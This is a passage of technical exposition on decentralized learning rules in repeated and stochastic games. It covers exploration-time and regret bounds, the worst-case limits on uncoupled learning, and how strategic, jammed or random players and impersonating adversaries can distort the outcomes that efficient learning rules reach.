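The best joint action then gets more than $M + \delta$ times as many endorsements on average as any other, which is enough to outweigh all the others combined. It must also be unique, because if two tie for best, the players may choose their parts from different joint actions.

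The required exploration time depends on the margin by which the best joint action wins. If $|A|$ is the number of all joint actions and $W_2$ is the second-largest welfare, the proof uses

$$\xi = \frac{\delta}{|A|\,M}\;\varepsilon^{\,n-W_2}, \qquad K = \frac{\ln(4MT\xi^2)}{2\xi^2}.$$

If the players' observed frequency for each joint action is within $\xi$ of its true value, they all choose the right action based on the counts. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a larger error, and this $K$ balances the loss from exploring against the risk of choosing wrongly for the rest of the game.

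For the prisoner's dilemma, set $\delta = 1$ and let each player's minimum be just below zero, so that it excludes nothing. With $M = 4$ and a gap of 0.7, the noise bound is $5^{-1/0.7}$, or 0.1003, which just allows $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The margin is then

$$\xi = \frac{0.1^{1.2}}{16} \approx 0.0039.$$

If the game lasts $T = 10^7$ rounds, the formula requires about 250,000 exploration rounds, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The chance that the players then commit to the wrong joint action is at most 0.3 per cent. Each tenfold increase in $T$ adds about 74,000 exploration rounds.

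The formula is conservative. After 1,000 exploration rounds, each player's count would be about 95 for A and 27 for B on average, so the players would almost always choose correctly.

This caution slows learning much more with ten players. Suppose the largest welfare is 7.8 and the second-largest 6.8. With 1,024 acceptable joint actions and $\delta = 1$, the noise has to be just below 0.001, and the formula requires about $10^{32}$ exploration rounds. Far fewer could be enough, but players would still endorse the best joint action only about once in four billion rounds. More noise speeds up learning, but players may then choose a worse joint action. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin observe the same trade-off in their ten-player simulations.

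Their theorem bounds the expected regret by an amount that grows only with $\log T$. The coefficient of $\log T$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2\xi^2} = \frac{|A|^2 M^2}{2\delta^2}\,\varepsilon^{-2(n-W_2)}.$$

Without the factor for the range of welfare, this is about 32,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and $10^{31}$ in the ten-player game. If all joint actions are acceptable and each player has $k$ actions, $|A|^2M^2$ alone equals $k^{4n}$. Logarithmic regret therefore guarantees that losses eventually grow slowly, but not that a large group will learn in a realistic time.

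Another drawback of the method is that the players stop reacting to each other after $K$ rounds, so they keep playing the old joint action if the payoffs later change. Players who follow the Marden–Young–Pao rule eventually respond to such a change.

### Strategies for changing states

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the scheme to stochastic games, also called Markov games. Each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not those of the other players. A strategy assigns one action to every state, and its value is the discounted sum of the rewards it brings.

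One round involves only one state, which is not enough to judge a strategy. Each player therefore draws a strategy at random and keeps it for a phase of $K$ rounds, playing a random action with small probability in each round. At the end of the phase, each player estimates the value of its strategy and that of its best reply to the others. It sends 0 if its strategy falls short of the best reply by more than a tolerance it chooses. Otherwise it sends 1 with a probability that rises with the estimated value. After enough phases, each player commits to the strategy for which every player sent 1 in the most phases.

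The tolerance determines how much weight equilibrium gets relative to welfare. The prisoner's dilemma can be treated as a stochastic game with one state, in which players care only about the current round. With zero tolerance, they can endorse only (B,B). With a tolerance of 0.06, they can also endorse (A,A), where a player gains 0.05 by switching alone. The other two joint actions remain excluded because one player could gain 1/3 by switching alone. The players then learn (A,A), which has higher welfare than (B,B). With unlimited tolerance, the scheme ignores equilibrium and maximises welfare over all joint strategies.

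Another version of the scheme does not completely separate exploration from exploitation. Before each phase, every player sends an extra bit indicating whether it wants to explore. If any player does, they all explore; otherwise, they all use their current best strategies. The probability of asking to explore in phase $k$ is proportional to $1/k$.

For both versions, Kiremitci and colleagues bound the expected regret by

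$$C_1 + C_2 \log T + C_3\, e\, T,$$

where $e$ is the probability of a random action within exploration phases and the other constants do not depend on $T$. The last term grows in proportion to time. It arises because players judge strategies while the others sometimes act at random, and the strategy that looks best under these conditions may be slightly worse once the random actions stop. The group then loses a small amount in every later round. A smaller $e$ reduces this loss, but players need longer phases to learn about actions they rarely try.

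The number of strategies causes a more serious problem. A player with two actions and ten states has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, strategies. Two such players have about a million joint strategies, and ten have about $10^{30}$. Even for two players with only two acceptable joint strategies, the theorem's formula requires more than $10^{14}$ exploration phases if $\delta = 1$. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a player needs to store counts only for the strategies it has tried, which saves memory but does not reduce the number of phases. They suggest restricting players to a smaller class of strategies, which may exclude the best one.

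### Time bounds for log-linear learning

Log-linear learning in a potential game has a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed. Let $\beta$ be the inverse temperature, so that $e^{-\beta}$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$. Maddux and colleagues prove the first bound for general potential games on the time until the expected potential is within a tolerance $\eta$ of its maximum. They assume that payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1 and that each of the $n$ players has $k \geq 4$ actions.

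If only one joint action comes within $\eta/2$ of the maximum, it is enough to set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\max\{\eta/2,\,\Delta\}}\;\ln\!\left[(k^n-1)\left(\frac{4}{\eta}-1\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in potential between the best joint action and the next best. As before, the noise has to be small enough for one joint action to outweigh $k^n - 1$ others. The number of rounds that then suffices is

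$$\frac{25\,n^2k^5}{16\pi^2}\;e^{4\beta}\left(\ln\ln k^n + \ln\beta + 2\ln\frac{4}{\eta}\right).$$

For a fixed game, this bound grows as a power of $1/\eta$, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially in $1/\eta$ and covered only special kinds of potential games. This bound still grows exponentially with the number of players, because $e^{4\beta}$ contains a power of $k^n$.

These bounds show how the time grows but are far too large to use as forecasts. For two players with four actions each, a gap of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\beta$ is 12.7 and the bound is about $10^{26}$ rounds. At that $\beta$, a player chooses even an action that lowers their payoff from 1 to 0 with a probability of about three in a million, so the players should be able to leave any inferior equilibrium within millions of rounds. With ten players, the bound rises to about $10^{66}$ rounds.

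Players can learn much faster when they are interchangeable, meaning that the potential depends only on how many players choose each action. Ten players with four actions each then have 286 distinct outcomes instead of about a million. Maddux and colleagues show that, in this case, the bound on learning time grows only polynomially with the number of players when the number of actions is fixed. They also prove similar bounds for binary log-linear learning and for players whose payoffs contain small errors.

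A designer may also be able to avoid very low noise by making payoff differences larger. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, study players who choose whether to join a task with their neighbours in a network. A player who joins gets 1 for each neighbour who also joins, minus a cost $\theta$ for every neighbour, whether or not that neighbour joins. More neighbours mean larger payoff differences, and in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the $\beta$ needed for reliable coordination is inversely proportional to that number. But the players may coordinate on the wrong action. With four neighbours each and $\theta = 0.6$, everyone gets 1.6 if all join and nothing if nobody does, yet the potential is largest when nobody joins.

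Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues argue that when the mixing time is exponential in the number of players, the stationary distribution loses its appeal as a prediction, and what the players do before they reach it becomes important. The same concern applies to stochastic stability.

### How fast any uncoupled rule can be

Better rules can reduce these times, but no rule can be fast in every large game. Maddux and colleagues attribute the exponential dependence on the number of players to the difficulty of maximising an arbitrary potential, which is an NP-complete problem. That argument depends on unproved assumptions about computation, but a simpler argument without them applies to players who have to learn their payoffs by playing.

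Suppose $n$ players have two actions each, and all of them get 0.9 at one joint action and less than 0.1 at every other. Suppose also that they can't infer the good joint action from the small payoffs. Each round tests only one joint action, so even a central controller who sees every payoff and never repeats a joint action has to try about half of the $2^n$ joint actions on average before finding the best one. This takes about 500 rounds for ten players and more than $10^{14}$ for fifty.

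Players who know their own payoff functions would not have to search in this game, since each already knows where it gets 0.9. But under an uncoupled rule, they can learn about one another's payoffs only from one another's actions. Suppose that at each of the $2^n$ joint actions, each of the first two players gets either 0 or 0.9, and that the other players always get 0. To find out whether a welfare of 1.8 is possible, the first two players must determine whether their lists of good joint actions overlap. A standard result in communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem together, shows that this can take a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists. Each player's choice between two actions conveys only one bit per round, so the number of rounds needed grows like $2^n$. The limit also applies to payoff-based players, who have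 even less information.

*How long to Pareto efficiency?* (Babichenko, 2014) gives a tight bound on the time that uncoupled players need to reach a joint action with the largest welfare. If they only need to reach some outcome that is Pareto optimal and individually rational, the time is still exponential in the number of players in the worst case. An outcome is individually rational if every player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

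Finding an equilibrium is no easier in the worst case. In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour prove exponential lower bounds on the communication needed to reach a pure or mixed Nash equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) studies these limits for players who only need to get close to an equilibrium. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, an earlier version of Hart and Mansour's work, reports similar exponential upper bounds for some very simple procedures, which leaves limited room to improve on crude search.

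Correlated equilibria are an exception. Hart and Mansour show that the communication needed to reach one grows only polynomially with the number of players. But the equilibrium reached may have much lower welfare than the efficient coarse correlated equilibrium that Borowski and colleagues' rule selects.

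## What one player can gain or spoil by using another rule

The efficiency theorem of Marden and colleagues holds only if every player follows the Marden–Young–Pao rule. But a component of a real system can jam, and a player with its own interests may prefer a different rule. Shah and Marden examine what happens when one player, the deviant, departs from the rule while the others follow it.

Their main example is another prisoner's dilemma:

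| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Row plays B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players follow the rule with $c = 2$, the stochastic potentials are 7 for (A,A), 7.2 for (B,A) and (A,B), and 7.6 for (B,B), so the efficient (A,A) is stable. The next table shows where play ends up if only the column player follows the rule, as the noise goes to zero.

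| Row player's behaviour | Long-run outcome | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | (A,A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Acts at random | all four equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Always plays A | (A,B) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always plays B | (B,B) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Uses a purpose-built rule | (B,A) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

### A random player and a fixed player

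If the row player picks A or B at random in every round, the column player's payoff soon changes whatever the column player does. Leaving a content state then has resistance zero instead of 2, as with noisy payoff readings, so the column player spends nearly all its time discontent and choosing at random.

In an interdependent game, one player who chooses actions at random is enough to unsettle the others, even in a group of a hundred, because that player has the same effect on them as one who is permanently discontent.

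A row player who always plays A does a different kind of damage. The column player then faces a one-player decision problem, with payoffs of 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B. Leaving either action takes one experiment, with resistance 2. Settling on A has resistance 0.5 and settling on B has resistance 0.2. B has the lowest potential, at 2.2, compared with 2.5 for A and 4 for permanent search. The column player therefore settles on B, and the row player gets nothing for playing its part of the efficient joint action. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the column player plays B about 87 per cent of the time.

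The column player at least does as well as it can here. With three players, a fixed player can also stop the other two from doing well. In another of Shah and Marden's examples, the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 are as follows when player 3 plays B:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

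When player 3 plays A, welfare never exceeds 0.2, so the efficient joint action is (A,B,B), with a welfare of 1. The full game is interdependent because player 2 can affect player 1 when player 3 plays A. But if player 3 always plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever player 2 does. Influence then runs only from player 1 to player 2, and player 1 settles on B, the action it prefers. With $c = 3$, (B,B,B) is stable because its potential is 10.9, compared with 11 for (A,B,B). Welfare at (B,B,B) is 0.2, although player 3 is playing its part of the efficient joint action.

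The gap of 0.1 is small, so the damage is complete only at very low noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the players still spend about a third of their time at (A,B,B) and 44 per cent at (B,B,B).

### Why no payoff-based rule is safe in every game

A more sophisticated payoff-based rule cannot avoid this. If player 2's payoff at (A,B,B) in the three-player game is changed from 0.9 to 0, and players 1 and 3 still get 0 and 0.1 there, the new game is also interdependent. Among the joint actions in which player 3 plays B, all those with the largest welfare now have player 1 playing B, whether welfare counts everyone's payoffs or only those of players 1 and 2.

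If player 3 always plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games. It observes only these payoffs, so it cannot tell the games apart, as in the earlier pair of games with one-way influence. But efficiency requires player 1 to play mostly A in the original game and mostly B in the changed one.

Shah and Marden add that this problem can occur even with interdependence, because a single fixed player can remove the influence the rule relies on.

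Shah and Marden's theorem also covers random players, but that part is less informative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a random row player plays A only half the time, so the column player cannot keep the pair at (A,A). They add that in some interdependent games, no payoff-based rule leads the other players even to the joint action that is best for them on average.

### Giving one's own payoff more weight

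A fixed or random player does harm without gaining from it, but a player can gain by changing one number in the rule. Suppose both players accept a payoff $u$ with probability $\varepsilon^{(1-u)/2}$, and the row player doubles its exponent to $1-u$. This doubles the weight of its payoff in the sum that the rule maximises. The weighted sum is $2 \times 0.8 + 0 = 1.6$ at (B,A) and $2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$ at (A,A), so (B,A) becomes stable.

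At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the row player is 2.8 times as likely to accept 0.8 as 0.5 before the change, and 7.9 times as likely after it. The column player is 5.6 times as likely to accept 0.5 as 0. The row player's preference for (B,A) now slightly outweighs the column player's preference for (A,A). The potentials are 6.7 and 6.75, so at this noise level the players still spend roughly 70 per cent as much time at (A,A) as at (B,A).

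Shah and Marden allow multipliers of the exponent up to 1. If the column player uses 1, the row player needs a multiplier above 5/3 to make (B,A) stable, which this limit rules out. But the limit is an assumption of the proof, and the column player cannot enforce it. If the row player uses 2 and $c = 2$, (B,A) is stable because it has the lowest potential, 7.4, compared with 7.5 for (A,A) and 8 for permanent search. With a multiplier above 5, the row player refuses so often that the pair mostly searches.

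In some games no multiplier lets the deviant secure its best outcome. Suppose that outcome gives the deviant 0.3 and the other player nothing, while another gives the deviant 0.2 and the other player 0.9. The deviant needs a multiplier above 9 to outweigh the other player's preference, but with $c = 2$ any multiplier above 1.43 makes permanent search more stable than the deviant's best outcome.

### A rule built to exploit the others

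Shah and Marden therefore design a rule that works for the deviant in every interdependent game. It resembles the original rule, with two changes:

- A content deviant never experiments. While its payoff stays the same, it becomes discontent with probability $\varepsilon^{\Phi(u)}$, where $\Phi$ increases with the payoff.
- After a change in its payoff, or during a search, it accepts $u$ with probability $\varepsilon^{\Psi(u)}$, where $\Psi$ decreases with the payoff.

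The deviating player disrupts any outcome that gives it less than its highest payoff and keeps its action when it gets that payoff. The other players eventually accept any payoff, even 0, so the deviating player only has to keep disrupting outcomes until the others settle on one that gives it its highest payoff.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Shah and Marden choose

$$\Phi(u) = \frac{2}{1+e^{7-10u}}, \qquad \Psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{10u-7}}.$$

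With the column player following the original rule, the resistances and potentials are:

| Recurrence class | Lowest resistance out | Resistance from $D$ | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.24 | 1.38 | 2.86 |
| (B,A) | 1.46 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| (A,B) | 0.002 | 1.20 | 2.91 |
| (B,B) | 0.01 | 1.79 | 3.50 |
| $D$ | 1.20 | – | 1.72 |

The original rule makes every joint action equally hard to leave. Here (B,A) is much harder to leave than the rest, and the row player alone determines this.

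In general, let player $j$ be the deviant among $n$ players, and let $K$ be the sum of $\Phi(U_j(a))$ over all joint actions. The same trees as for the original rule give $D$ a potential of $K$ and each joint action $a$ the potential

$$\gamma(a) = K - \Phi(U_j(a)) + \Psi(U_j(a)) + \sum_{i \neq j} \big(1-U_i(a)\big).$$

The last sum lies between 0 and $n-1$. The deviant chooses its functions so that $\Phi - \Psi$ exceeds $n-1$ at its highest payoff and is negative at every lower payoff. The potential is then below $K$ wherever the deviant gets its highest payoff and above $K$ everywhere else. The others' payoffs can therefore affect only which of the deviant's highest-payoff outcomes is selected.

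To choose such functions, the deviant must know the number of players and the gap between its own highest and second-highest payoffs, as well as the highest payoff itself. A payoff-based player does not know these at the start. The noise must also be low. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a stay at (B,A) lasts about 24,000 rounds, but the column player accepts its payoff of 0 only once in a thousand tries, so the pair searches for a long time between stays. Steeper functions would lengthen the stays.

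### Why efficient rules reward distortion

Shah and Marden prove that for any payoff-based rule, there is an interdependent game in which the rule is inefficient or some player has a reason to abandon it.

Let $F$ be any payoff-based rule that leads to efficient joint actions in all such games. The row player keeps using $F$, but first applies the nonlinear transformation described earlier, which leaves 0 unchanged and turns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. Since $F$ uses only a player's own actions and payoffs, play unfolds exactly as if everyone followed $F$ honestly in a game with the distorted payoffs. That game is still interdependent, because the distortion turns different payoffs into different numbers. By assumption, $F$ therefore leads to the joint action with the largest distorted sum:

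| Joint action | True sum | Distorted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| (A,B) | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| (B,A) | 0.8 | **0.90** |
| (B,B) | 0.4 | 0.21 |

The row player ends up at (B,A), where its true payoff is 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it gets at (A,A). Its new behaviour is also a payoff-based rule, so $F$ gives it a reason to switch.

The proof does not depend on how $F$ works, so it also covers rules not yet invented. It does not show that distortion benefits a player in every game, or that a player will know which distortion to use. The gain can also be small at practical noise levels. If $F$ is the Marden–Young–Pao rule and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the approximate formula for long-run shares gives the row player an average of 0.46 if it is honest and 0.53 if it distorts.

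If both players use this distortion, (B,A) and (A,B) tie at 0.9 and the players spend half their time at each. As the noise goes to zero, their average payoffs are:

| | Column is honest | Column distorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is honest** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Row distorts** | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The choice between honesty and distortion is another prisoner's dilemma.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, find the same pattern among people who let learning software play for them. The software observes everyone's actions and minimises regret. In one example, two firms compete by choosing output, and each has a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report this cost truthfully to their software, each earns 1/36. If only one reports 3/8 instead, it earns 1/32, because its software produces more and the rival's produces less. When both firms choose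 their reports strategically, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. In another example, however, misreporting leaves both users better off than truthful reporting would.

### Odd players and adversaries in log-linear learning

The random and fixed players come from earlier work on learners who mostly choose best or better replies. Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019), in *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, showed that one such player can change the long-run behaviour of a whole population. Akbar, Jaleel and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Learning in Games With Heterogeneous Players*, added strategic players. They call a stable joint action robust if a small fraction of odd players cannot change what the rest do in the long run, and derive sufficient conditions for this using Ellison's radius and coradius. They also identify networks in which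 one odd player can change everyone's behaviour. For example, if the central player in a star network never changes its action, the others have nobody else to match.

Log-linear learning can work even with the deviants that make the Marden–Young–Pao rule fail, if every player's payoff is welfare. If the row player in the prisoner's dilemma always plays A, the column player compares a welfare of 1 from A with 0.8 from B, and plays A. If the row player acts at random, A is still better against either action. However, log-linear learning requires far more information than a payoff-based player has.

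An adversary can still mislead such players by changing the payoffs they perceive. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, study a coordination game on a network. Two neighbours get $1+\alpha$ each if both choose $x$, 1 each if both choose $y$, and nothing otherwise. Without the adversary, log-linear learning selects $x$ for everyone. The adversary poses as an extra neighbour who always plays $y$, so each player it contacts sees an additional payoff of 1 from $y$.

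Suppose $n$ players stand in a ring and the adversary permanently contacts $k$ of them. The potential is $n(1+\alpha)$ if everyone plays $x$ and $n+k$ if everyone plays $y$, so the adversary can make $y$ stable if $\alpha < k/n$, as long as it spreads its contacts evenly around the ring.

An adversary that contacts $k$ random players in each round has a threshold of 1/2, whether it contacts one player or all but one. To leave the all-$x$ state, a player whose neighbours both play $x$ has to switch to $y$. If the adversary is in contact with that player, the player gets 1 instead of $2(1+\alpha)$, so the resistance is $1+2\alpha$. After that, $y$ can spread around the ring without further resistance, each time the adversary contacts the next player. To leave the all-$y$ state, a player without contact has to switch to $x$ and gets 0 instead of 2, so the resistance is 2, and $x$ can then spread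 in the same way. So $y$ is stable if $1+2\alpha < 2$, which means $\alpha < 1/2$. The number of contacts affects how often a given player is in contact, but not the resistances.

An adversary that sees everyone's actions and can move its contacts is stronger still. For a ring of ten players, it can make $y$ stable when $\alpha$ is below these values:

| Players contacted | Fixed contacts | Random contacts | Contacts that respond to play |
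|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

*The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) measures the welfare lost to such attacks. If $\alpha = 0.5$, an adversary that responds to play but does not know the network can reduce welfare in a ring to two thirds of the maximum. If each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side, the same adversary can do no damage, however many players it contacts. Extra links help because they make the false neighbour a smaller share of the neighbours a player sees. They do not help players who follow the Marden–Young–Pao rule beside a random player, since any change in payoff can make those players discontent.

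### If one engineer controls every component

The results about strategic deviants apply when the players are drivers or firms, or when the turbines in a wind farm belong to different companies. They do not apply when a designer specifies both the objective and the learning rule of every agent, as Li and Marden describe. For example, if one owner runs the whole wind farm and wants the most total power, no turbine will be set to distort its readings for private gain.

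Components can fail even when a designer controls the system. A jammed turbine acts as a player whose action never changes, and a turbine with a broken controller may act at random. Temporary faults matter less, because once everyone follows the rule again, the process approaches the same long-run distribution from any starting point. If the repaired component restarts in the discontent state, it also makes the others search, so the group does not have to wait for an experiment.

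Communication can help when a component is permanently jammed. In the three-player example, if player 2 broadcasts its mood to player 1, as in Menon and Baras's rule, discontent can spread both ways between them, and they settle on the joint action that gives them 0.9 together instead of 0.2. A jammed component can also broadcast its own mood if it can still measure its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a row player stuck on A would keep reporting discontent at (A,B), where it gets 0, and the pair would spend most of its time at (A,A). Messages do not help against a random player because payoffs keep changing, so the others would have to average over long phases.

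Messages can make matters worse when one player is strategic. In the one-bit scheme of Kiremitci and colleagues, each player sets its own minimum acceptable payoff. A row player that sets this minimum just below 0.8 endorses only (B,A). The honest column player occasionally endorses (B,A) too, so it is the only outcome that both players ever endorse.

A minimum acceptable payoff can also protect the honest player. If the column player refused every payoff below 0.3, it would never settle at (B,A). A row player that always played B would then face random choices and average 0.5, no more than it gets at (A,A). But such a rule would miss the efficient joint action in any game where efficiency requires a player to accept less than 0.3, so it does not contradict Shah and Marden's theorem.

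### Detecting and punishing a deviant

Players who see more than their own payoffs can remove the incentive to deviate from a learning rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, prove that if players observe everyone's actions and payoffs, there are learning rules that maximise the total payoff and leave no player able to gain by switching to another rule. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, look for rules that remain in equilibrium even after players have failed to follow them for a while. They find such rules for repeated auctions in which bidders see only the winning bids.

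*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows how two players can detect each other's deviations from prescribed learning rules. The players first try all joint actions in a fixed order, so that both learn both payoff tables and can see if the other plays out of order. Afterwards, each player can calculate what the other's rule prescribes. If that rule is random, the player compares the other's choices with the prescribed probabilities over longer and longer periods. A player that detects a deviation switches permanently to the behaviour that minimises the deviant's best possible payoff.

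In the prisoner's dilemma, the column player would punish by always playing B. The row player could get 0.8 until it was caught, but at most 0.2 from then on, so its long-run average would fall below the 0.5 it gets at (A,A). A payoff-based column player cannot carry out this threat, because when its payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, the cause may be an experiment that the rule prescribes. In a larger group, it also would not know whom to punish.

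Bajaj and colleagues prove that if players observe each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, then for some classes of games no rule can keep a deviant's relative gain below a fixed limit. A player who does not know the deviant's payoffs may not know which action would hurt the deviant. Games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed or exactly aligned can be exceptions, because each player's own payoff then reveals the other's.
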